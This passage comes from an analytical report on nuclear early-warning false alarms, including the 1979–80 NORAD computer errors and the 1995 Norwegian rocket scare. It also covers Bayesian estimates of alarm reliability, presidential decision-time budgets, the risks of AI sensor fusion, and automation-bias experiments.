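| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, soon reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| About 13 minutes | The Pentagon opens a Missile Display Conference; its screen soon shows 220 land-based missiles that have all already landed |
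| About 25 minutes | The Pentagon opens a Threat Assessment Conference; Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| About 27 minutes | Atlantic Command wrongly reports signs of submarine-launched missiles |
| 32 minutes | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD replied that it saw no missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts decided the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes.

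It still took half an hour to end the incident. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to close the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other precautions. The National Security Archive found that Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and that it stayed in the air for several hours.

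On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. A software fix installed after the first incident failed to catch the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported no confidence in the displays soon after a Missile Display Conference opened, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

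The records conflict on some details of that day. Hart and Goldwater put the start at 3:38 p.m., while Budura puts it at 3:49. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a Threat Assessment Conference for 6 June, but the Senate report does not. GAO's listing is probably wrong, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, puts the incident below that level.

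The engineers' diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip was also not certain. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

In the best-known story from these months, told in Robert Gates's memoir, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, hears in a 3 a.m. call that some 250 missiles are on their way. In a second call the number is 2,200, and in a third, one minute before he plans to ring the president, he hears that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, and the numbers are close to the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's screen, although Gates also mentions an exercise tape, which belongs to the November alarm. If June is right, Brzezinski heard about the 2,200 missiles several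 minutes after the duty officers had, by Brown's account, recognised the error.

### How often alarms went further

Most alarms never got beyond the lowest level of conference. Hart and Goldwater give these figures:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine Missile Display Conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
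| Threat Assessment Conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conferences | 0 | 0 |

They add that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference, the level that would have brought in the president.

Besides the alarms of 9 November and 3 June, two Threat Assessment Conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon tracked a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarines fired missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's predicted landing area included part of North America. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles, while William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, mentions only two in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). He also recorded that SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference opened. The conference ended after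 five minutes, once the officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

The number of false alarms depends on what one counts. Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven since 1960, or about 0.4 a year, and that NORAD had reported no confidence in any of them. The four Threat Assessment Conferences, by contrast, came within nine months. NORAD told the Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had not kept records before June 1980.

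### How likely an alarm is to be real

These figures help with a short calculation. Let *a* be the number of real attacks the system detects per year, on average, and *f* the number of false alarms. Over a long period, the share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

All the rates that follow are illustrative. Suppose *a* is 0.001, or one attack in a thousand years, and *f* is 1, or one false alarm a year. In a thousand years the system would produce about 1,001 alarms, one of them real, so any given alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a remarkable engineering improvement, but it would raise that chance only to about 1%. The chance would reach 50% only if false alarms were as rare as attacks.

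A false-alarm rate of 1 a year roughly matches the American record of that period. No record supports the attack rate, because there has never been an attack. Assuming that an attack is ten times more likely would make the answer ten times larger, again about 1%.

If *a* rises to 0.1 a year during a crisis, the chance of an attack in any one month is a little under 1%. If *f* stays at 1, an alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real.

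But *f* may rise as well. Both sides move forces and may fire missiles in exercises, crews may be running unfamiliar equipment, and an adversary may be jamming the sensors. Commanders may also lower the threshold for an alert. If *f* rises to 5, the chance that an alarm is real falls back to about 2%, and the chance of at least one false alarm during a month-long crisis rises from 8% to 34%. An officer who allows for the greater risk of attack, but not for the extra false alarms, will trust the warning too much.

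The formula treats all alarms alike, but officers also see the details of each alarm and can use them to update the odds that it is real. Those odds start at *a* to *f*. Each new piece of evidence multiplies them by the chance of seeing that evidence in a real attack, divided by the chance of seeing it in a false alarm. If a screen shows 220 missiles as already landed when nothing has exploded, the odds fall almost to zero.

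### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack, applies the same principle. If *a* = 0.001 and *f* = 1 again, and the second sensor confirms every real attack but only 1 in 1,000 false alarms, then 0.001 false alarms a year get past both sensors. That equals the rate of real attacks, so a confirmed alarm has about a 50% chance of being real, up from 0.1%.

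Now suppose the two sensors share software, and a fault in it makes the second sensor confirm 1 false alarm in 10. Then it confirms 0.1 false alarms a year, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is a real attack is only about 1%. In both cases, the screen would show an attack confirmed by two sensors.

| Illustrative case | *a* per year | *f* per year | Chance the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
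| One sensor | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Crisis, more attacks only | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Crisis, more false alarms too | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Shared software wrongly confirms 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |

Even in the best case here, a president would face an alarm with only about a 50% chance of being real. A third check as good and as independent as the second would raise that chance to 99.9%, provided that it too confirmed every real attack.

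A second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. If it misses one real attack in ten, a negative reading lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. Officers had this kind of evidence in November 1979 and June 1980, because the faults were in the computers and message equipment and did not affect the sensors.

AI could remove that evidence if engineers used it to fuse the sensor data. Suppose a satellite records a bright streak that is really sunlight on cloud. At about the time a missile would come into radar view, a radar picks up a faint echo that would be discarded as noise on its own. A fusion program with both inputs may classify the echo as probably a missile because of the satellite data. It then displays a single track with a high score, apparently supported by two sensors. But the radar has added very little evidence, since the program accepted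 the echo only because of the satellite.

This is often the right way to follow an object. Two weak signals together can reveal a real missile that neither sensor would have found alone, and a good program would allow for the weakness of the echo. But it is a mistake to count the result as two confirmations, so fusion can make an alarm harder to check even as it improves detection. A fault in the program, or a pattern it learned from the same simulated attacks for both sensors, would also make their agreement weaker evidence of a real missile.

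Engineers can avoid much of this by having separate software judge each sensor's data before a third program combines them. The display would then show whether the radar had detected the missile on its own. The separate checks would be somewhat less sensitive, but the display could also show the combined result.

### Checking a conclusion without its reasons

In June 1980 the duty officers rejected the alarm long before anyone knew about the chip. They didn't need to understand why the machine was wrong, because they could compare its output with something else. That is encouraging for AI, whose reasoning may be impossible to follow in the time available. An operator who cannot follow the reasoning still has to answer several questions:

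- Is the software working on live data, or has a test or exercise got in?
- Which sensors detected the object, and did each do so on its own?
- Does the detection appear in the sensor's own data, at the time and place on the screen?
- Have engineers tested the software on events of this kind?
- Would an attack like this make sense, given its size, its targets and the political situation?

Opaque software makes the second and fourth questions especially hard to answer, because even its developers may not know whether a particular event falls outside the range in which it works well.

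Some AI systems produce explanations, for example by highlighting the measurements that raised a score. These can expose an obvious mistake, but they are not independent evidence that an alarm is real. If a faulty sensor supplies the wrong speed for an object and this triggers a false alarm, an explanation that lists speed as the main reason is still accurate.

A learned program's errors may also be harder to spot. The chip that failed in 1980 produced absurd numbers that differed from screen to screen. A program trained on realistic attacks is more likely to turn bad data into a plausible attack, and if every command centre receives its output, they will all see the same one. Two of the three clues that Hart and Goldwater list would then be missing. The third, that the sensors show no attack, would be available only to someone who could see the sensor data separately.

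This is the main case for giving operators access to raw data, though "raw" is a relative term. In 1979 and 1980 officers' displays drew directly on the sensor stations, where computers had already processed the data. Few people could judge a missile attack from unprocessed infrared images in a few minutes. An operator needs each sensor's own report, from before the point where a shared fault could have changed it.

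Even in 1980, this access was incomplete. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars fed all four main command posts directly, but the other radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles attributed to the northern radars, SAC had no direct feed from those radars and had to rely on the satellites and on what NORAD told it.

Separate processing also has drawbacks. A second system can produce more false alarms, and somebody has to decide which system to believe when they disagree. The Pentagon's first repair after June 1980 was to switch NORAD to a backup computer that, according to the Department of Defense memo, would give all the command centres the same information. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) later listed among the system's problems that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did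 not process data identically.

A conference goes better if everybody is looking at the same picture, and incompatible computers cause errors. But in June 1980, differences between the screens helped to show that the data were false. A warning centre can have both advantages if it uses a common picture for discussion and a separately processed one for checking. The second system would need funding through long periods when it seemed to add nothing. The National Security Archive notes that before November 1979 NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a test centre, at a cost that GAO put at $16 million.

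Other, cheaper repairs also made alarms easier to check. NORAD changed its line-test message, which had looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero, and installed a display of what it was sending out. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the change, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first under most conditions. This check reduces needless alerts but uses up some of the time the bombers would need to escape.

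### From false alarms to the risk of war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how often a false alarm might lead to inadvertent war between Russia and the United States, which they defined as one country launching its missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

Their model treats false alarms as random events with a steady average rate. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to combine to cause an accident, to trace how an alarm could lead to a launch. Each step has a probability that officers or leaders fail to recognise the error. The model also includes crises, which begin at random and make leaders more likely to believe an alarm. In one version leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and in another only during a crisis. Across the two versions, estimates of the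 yearly probability of inadvertent war range from about 0.001% to about 7%.

The range is so wide because there is no data for the last steps. There are public counts of American conferences, but no president has ever had to decide on a launch in a Missile Attack Conference, so Barrett and his co-authors had to use judgement for that step. They had little information about Russia's false alarms, so they relied largely on American figures for both countries. Much of the American data is from the Cold War, and the result depends on how far those rates still apply.

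The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its estimate of the risk. The risk is roughly the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. Cutting the rate of false alarms by a factor of ten cuts the risk equally only if the chance that each one leads to a launch stays the same. If leaders believed the rarer alarms ten times as readily, the risk would not fall.

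### Did the safeguards work?

Brown concluded from the November alarm that the system had worked as designed, with people able to "override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June, because the people in the system had judged the false data correctly.

Much of the record supports them. Officers doubted the alarms within minutes, nobody brought the president into a conference, and starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering it to attack. SAC had good reason to start engines early, since bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Officers could compare NORAD's data with other data because the system was designed with direct feeds to several command centres.

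Brown was less confident in private by June 1980. He told Carter that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious, although he still trusted the human safeguards. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived while the erroneous data was coming in.

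The safeguards did not cover the danger of foreign reactions. After the November alarm, in a message passed on by Secretary of State Vance (1979), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors must be ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". No warning system can meet that standard, but Brezhnev had reason to worry, because American aircraft taking off on a false alarm might look like preparations for an attack. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

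Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if there had been a serious confrontation. He also thinks that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, officials avoided asking what was wrong with the organisation. Test data reappeared in March 1980 and the twos reappeared on 6 June, each after a repair, which fits his view.

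The number of cases is also small. If a Threat Assessment Conference counts as a success when it ends without escalating, all four succeeded. With 95% confidence, that rules out only a failure rate above 53%. The 147 lower-level conferences on possible threats give a tighter limit of about 2% per conference, but many of those threats were easy to dismiss.

The most serious weakness in the reassuring view is that in the November and June alarms the computers reported missiles that the sensors had not detected. The alarm of 3 October 1979, which began with a radar, was harder to check. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening at four in the morning as NORAD repeated that it had "high confidence in the system", and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar was tracking a real object, so confidence in the equipment could not establish what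 it was. The duty officer decided against a higher alert partly because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting made sense for one missile that seemed likely to fall in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon, but a president who wants to launch before the warheads land cannot wait for the predicted time of impact to pass.

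## Machine-speed alerts and the minutes left for judgement

A president who wants to launch before the warheads land has only as long as the missiles take to arrive. Detection, assessment, the conference call, the briefing and the transmission of the order each take part of that time, and the president has only the rest to decide.

### The time budget

A Russian intercontinental missile takes up to 30 minutes to reach the United States. An article from the Arms Control Association gives 15 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine near the coast. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives 9 to 12 minutes. In the table, the intercontinental column follows Blair's timeline, and the submarine column follows Marsh's example of a 12-minute flight.

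| Stage (minutes after launch) | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 2 |
| Warning centres make a first assessment | 4 | 2.5 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | no time allowed for this |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | no time allowed for this |
| Radar confirms the attack | 10–15 | 5.5–9.5 |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | 6–9 at best |
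| Order goes out, crews check it and unlock the missiles | 17–22 | 9–12, including launch |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | |
| First warheads land | 27–30 | 12 |

In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. But radar may not confirm the attack until minute 15, which would leave the president two minutes to deliberate with evidence from both kinds of sensor.

Marsh found that a submarine missile would leave the president three minutes at most to decide, and none if the radar was slow to pick it up. She assumed that sending the order and launching would take three minutes. If they take six, no time is left even in the best case. Blair's steps also leave no time in a 15-minute flight, since they take ten minutes before the president starts to deliberate and five between the decision and the first launch.

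Marsh expected submarine-launched missiles to hit bomber bases and command centres, so that intercontinental missiles could follow while US forces were paralysed. In such an attack, the president's most urgent problem would be giving an order while still alive and able to communicate. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president died before acting, it would be very difficult to get a valid order from a successor.

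Estimates of how long a president would have to decide during an intercontinental attack vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and Marsh estimates 14 to 21. Much of the gap arises because Marsh counts all the time between NORAD's assessment and the last moment for an order, without subtracting the time needed to find the president, connect advisers or explain the options. The lower figures are probably closer to what a president would experience.

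Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, expects only minutes of warning for regional missiles, and India and Pakistan are an extreme case. On its most efficient path, a ballistic missile covers a short distance *R* in roughly √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 kilometres apart, so the flight would take a little over six minutes, or about seven including the time the engine burns. In Blair's timeline, the first assessment and the steps between decision and launch together take nine minutes, so even a leader who decided instantly would be too late to launch before the missile arrived. India would also need time to convene the council that makes the decision.

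This estimate uses distance alone, since neither government publishes its procedures. But it suggests that neither could launch on warning and still have a person properly judge the warning first. Their leaders would have to wait for the first explosion, decide in advance, or act on signs of an attack before any missile had left the ground.

### Precautions that start before anyone has judged the alarm

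Some military moves begin while officers are still checking whether an alarm is real. Marsh writes that participants in a Threat Assessment Conference would order steps to protect the forces, such as preparing bombers for take-off. The head of Strategic Air Command could also send bombers into the air on his own authority, and bombers, unlike missiles, could be called back.

Such precautions have to start early to be useful, so procedures tie them to the alert itself and not to a finished judgement. In June 1980 bomber crews were starting their engines before any conference had opened. The faster the alert, the larger the share of these precautions that happens before a person has assessed the evidence. The Pentagon's 2026 request for software that could pass alerts directly to other machines shows how the remaining time for assessment might disappear. No public document connects that software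 to nuclear forces, but if it were connected, crews could be running to their aircraft before an analyst had read the alert.

An adversary can see some of the steps a country takes in response to a warning. An account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm might then reinforce itself. One country raises its readiness while it checks a warning. Its adversary detects the change and takes its own precautions, which the first country detects and treats as confirmation of the original alarm.

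A country would launch aircraft and send submarines to sea before attacking, but it would also do so if it feared an attack. These movements are therefore weak evidence of an attack, especially to an observer who knows that its own forces moved first. A warning centre may not know that, or may not have time to work it out.

Cold War procedures could make the problem worse. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, cite Blair's account of how NORAD reached high confidence that an attack was under way. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (the general judgement of how likely an attack was), and positive signs from two of the three were enough. In a crisis the strategic intelligence would already be positive, partly because of the adversary's precautions, so a false signal from one faulty sensor could be enough for high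 confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

No known false alarm has completed this loop. A government could reduce the chance of one doing so by having a person assess the alarm before any visible move, and by telling the adversary at once if it launches aircraft in error. Waiting for the assessment is risky, though, because bombers near the coast might have less than ten minutes to escape a submarine missile.

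### False alarms that outlast the deadline

A simple model connects the time budget to the risk of error. Suppose that the time needed to expose a false alarm is random and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* minutes. The chance that a false alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is then

P(unresolved) = e^(−*w*/*m*)

If false alarms take an average of three minutes to resolve, about 19% remain unresolved after five minutes and about 4% after ten. These figures are illustrative because the three-minute average is an assumption. It is a reasonable one, since Barrett and colleagues used a range of one to six minutes, with 3.5 as the most likely value.

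| Minutes available | Mean of 1 minute | Mean of 3 minutes | Mean of 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8% | 43% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 19% | 43% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 10% | 31% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 19% |

The exponential curve probably understates how many false alarms remain unresolved after a long delay. It assumes that an alarm still unexplained after ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as a new one. In practice, officers resolve the easy cases quickly and are left with the hard ones. Suppose that 90% of false alarms take one minute on average to expose and the other 10% take 21. The overall mean is still three minutes, but about 4% of false alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, instead of 0.1%. For the hard cases, a few extra minutes help much less than the table suggests.

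Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) made this kind of comparison in *Accidental Nuclear War*, using NORAD's data on false alarms. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless their country adopted launch on warning, and they saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. They concluded that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

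In the models of the 1980s, "launch on warning" meant acting on one kind of sensor, while "launch under attack" meant waiting for both satellites and radar. Launch on warning can therefore give leaders more time to decide, but with weaker evidence that the attack is real. In the figures that Barrett and colleagues took from Wallace's article, skipping the radar raises the best guess for an American president's time from about 15 minutes to 20 against intercontinental missiles, and from zero to about three against submarine missiles. For a Russian leader facing submarine missiles, the best guess is zero either way. In the earlier illustrative example, losing the second sensor cut the chance that an alarm was real from 50% to 0.1%.

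The probability can be as high as 50% even if officers resolve most alarms quickly. In its busiest year between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats. At that rate, there would be about 21 in a 30-day crisis. If 4% of conferences lasted more than ten minutes, the chance of at least one lasting that long would be 58%. At the lowest yearly rate in the same data, 43 conferences, it would be 13%. This calculation, which is not Wallace's own, shows how heavily such results depend on which alarms one counts.

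Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, when NORAD settled most of them routinely, before any senior decision was needed. She counted as false alarms only displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for defended territory, and by that definition there had been none since 1980. She also objected to their assumption that a country would retaliate automatically if an alarm outlasted the deadline. But she too concluded that accidental war would be significantly more likely with a policy of launch on warning than with one of launch under attack.

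The 50% is therefore best read as the chance of a dangerous alarm under a policy of acting on unresolved warnings. The chance of war would be lower because a leader can still refuse to act, but nobody has data on how often leaders would refuse.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what appeared to be a four-stage missile and could not immediately identify it.

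Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) brings together Western and Russian accounts of what followed. The rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile. Russian planners feared that a single Trident might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars just before a larger attack, so they could not assume one missile was harmless.

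Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. One Russian newspaper reported that the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the alert system "up to the top", including President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Officers then assessed the rocket and ended the alert within minutes. If Sokov is right, the automatic alert reached the president's briefcase before officers had finished assessing the rocket. Sokov added that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews, but David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* reported a heightened alert throughout Russia's strategic forces.

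Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an arms control expert, wrote that Yeltsin had only a few minutes to decide and that his officers were believed to have advised a launch. None of the Russian accounts in the collection confirms that they gave this advice.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably didn't go beyond the command centre of the early-warning forces. He argues that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and rates the danger at about three out of ten.

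Yeltsin said that he had used the briefcase for the first time "yesterday" and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. The *Financial Times* printed this on 27 January, two days after the launch. A Russian military newspaper later wrote that he spoke on the 26th, which would make "yesterday" the day of the launch. But he could have said the same thing after a staged briefing.

Several people had reasons to exaggerate the danger. Russia was fighting badly in Chechnya, and *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. *Izvestia* reported that the early-warning forces were resisting a takeover by another branch of the military and could use the incident to show their worth. Russian officers who denied any danger also had an interest, since they were defending their own system.

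In all the accounts, Russian equipment or staff at first classified the rocket as a possible attack, and officers realised within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. The evidence that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch is weak. It is still unclear whether the alarm reached him in real time.

The answer affects estimates of risk. Barrett and colleagues count 1995 as the one case in which a false alarm reached a leader in calm times and the leader did not launch. From that case, their formula gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch on the next such alarm. Without it, the average would be one in two, but there would be one fewer example of an alarm reaching a leader. Because one disputed incident changes the estimates this much, they mostly reflect the modellers' starting assumptions.

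Chatham House draws a lesson about sharing information. Russia had received a notice before the launch that would have explained the rocket, and a faster sensor would not have provided that explanation. Better software for recognising missiles might even have raised the alarm sooner, since the object really was a large multi-stage rocket.

### Does AI give leaders more time?

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide by delivering relevant information quickly and accurately. Hays adds that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more participants. But Higgins also sees a risk that states will use this speed to rush their own responses, and Shanahan thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

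AI can shorten only part of the time budget. Software cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon, or make a sleeping president answer the telephone sooner. In Blair's timeline the first assessment runs from minute 1 to minute 4, so an instant assessment would save about three minutes. Software might save a little more time in preparing the briefing.

If the president gets all three spare minutes, the time to deliberate rises from seven minutes to ten. With a mean of three minutes to expose a false alarm, the share of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline then falls from 10% to 4%. But commanders might prefer to keep the three minutes as a safety margin, because in Blair's timeline the last US missiles leave their silos at minute 27, just as the first warheads could land. If the order has to come three minutes earlier, the president still has seven minutes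 and the share stays at 10%.

The gain also disappears if the AI's assessment is harder to check than the one it replaces. If the mean time to expose an error doubles to six minutes, 19% of false alarms are still unresolved after ten minutes, compared with the original 10% after seven. Speeding up the check helps far more than speeding up the alert. If software helped people expose errors twice as fast, only about 1% of false alarms would remain unresolved after seven minutes, with no extra time. In 1995, a program could have helped in this way by finding Norway's notice and showing it to the radar crew.

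US Strategic Command aims to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but that aim leaves open who would get the minutes saved. A procedure could reserve them for the president by keeping the current deadline for an order, but no public US document sets out such a procedure. Even with one, Shanahan's warning that a real crisis may leave no time to question AI's part in the intelligence would apply unless staff used some of the extra minutes to question it.

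### Faster weapons and China's warning system

New weapons could take away more time than AI saves. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which detach from a rocket and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, shorten the warning mainly because they fly lower than ordinary ballistic warheads. They are no faster over long distances. Because the Earth curves, a warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into a radar's view about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider at 50 kilometres does so only about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres per second, the glider would cover those 800 kilometres in under three minutes. It can also turn, which makes its target hard to predict.

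Satellites would still detect the rocket at launch, so the main loss is radar confirmation. That confirmation would also be lost for a weapon approaching from the south, since, as Hays points out, the United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Pentagon agencies are adding satellites that can follow such weapons in flight, which would restore some of the time. But these rely on infrared, as the launch-detecting satellites do, so agreement between the two would not count as dual phenomenology. Some weapons may give no warning at all. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to reach their targets undetected.

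China may be moving towards launch on warning just as these weapons arrive. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, examines a Chinese government white paper from November 2025. The white paper repeats China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and also lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. This wording is consistent with launch on warning, but also with a force that would absorb an attack and then retaliate quickly. The US government's belief that China is changing its policy therefore remains an inference.

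According to one study that Saalman cites, nuclear orders will pass directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. That would save time but remove officers who might question an order. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) says that warning systems tend to produce more false alarms in their early years. The Soviet satellites that mistakenly reported five American missiles in September 1983 had entered service only the year before, according to Chatham House. If China starts to rely on its warning system for launch decisions, it may do so when the system is least reliable.

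### Giving up launch on warning

The most direct way to give leaders more time is to stop planning to launch before incoming warheads land. The Union of Concerned Scientists recommends that the United States remove options to launch before impact from its war plans and take its missiles off high alert. Removing the options changes what a president is asked to decide in the first half-hour. Taking missiles off alert goes further, because crews would need longer to launch them whatever the president wanted. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, suggest treating both measures as ways to maximise the president's time.

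Defenders of prompt launch reply that the option helps deter an attack on the silos. Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses add that a president might benefit from acting before an enemy disables the command system, and that holding back could sometimes leave the country worse off.

The usual answer to the deterrence objection is that an attacker could not expect to destroy submarines at sea, and so would face retaliation even if it destroyed the silos. This is convincing about the weapons' survival, but submarines also need an order to fire. If the first strike killed the president and cut the communication links, surviving missiles might be of little use for some time. The objection is therefore strongest where command is fragile. A country would have much less need to launch on warning if it could reliably keep a successor alive and in contact with its submarines;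 otherwise, it might keep the policy or turn to automatic retaliation.

Opponents of taking missiles off alert also worry that in a crisis each side might rush to make its missiles ready again, and that the other could mistake this for preparation for an attack, just as it might misread bombers taking off. This objection does not apply to changing only the plans, since nothing visible has to be reversed, but an adversary could not verify such a change. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or only once an attack was over. That ambiguity would let a president quietly drop launch on warning without losing much deterrence, but Russia and China would then have no reason to relax their own postures in return.

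Keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast would give that side more warning time without taking any weapon off alert. In a preprint of their model, Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly probability of inadvertent war would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% if either the United States or Russia did this, and to 0.3% if both did. The absolute figures are very uncertain, and the benefit depends on the other side believing that the submarines have moved. That would be hard to prove for a country that hides its submarines so that they can survive an attack.

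## Why operators stop questioning a reliable machine

Extra time and independent evidence help only if an officer thinks to use them. In 1979 and 1980, officers at the warning centres did so almost at once. Their equipment occasionally sent false data, which may be one reason they were quick to doubt it. A machine that almost never erred would give them much less reason to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

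An operator may act on a false alert even though other instruments contradict it, which psychologists call an error of commission. In a warning centre, this could mean reporting high confidence in an attack that the radars do not show. An operator may also miss something because the machine did not flag it, which is called an error of omission. For example, officers may miss a real missile that the software has classed as clutter. They may also believe a false alarm because a program for detecting faulty equipment flagged nothing and they assumed that the equipment worked.

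People who leave a task to a machine for months or years may also lose the skill to do it themselves, or the habit of watching closely, and then they can't catch an error even when they try.

### Students with a fallible assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

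Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, although the correct reading was on the same screen every time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

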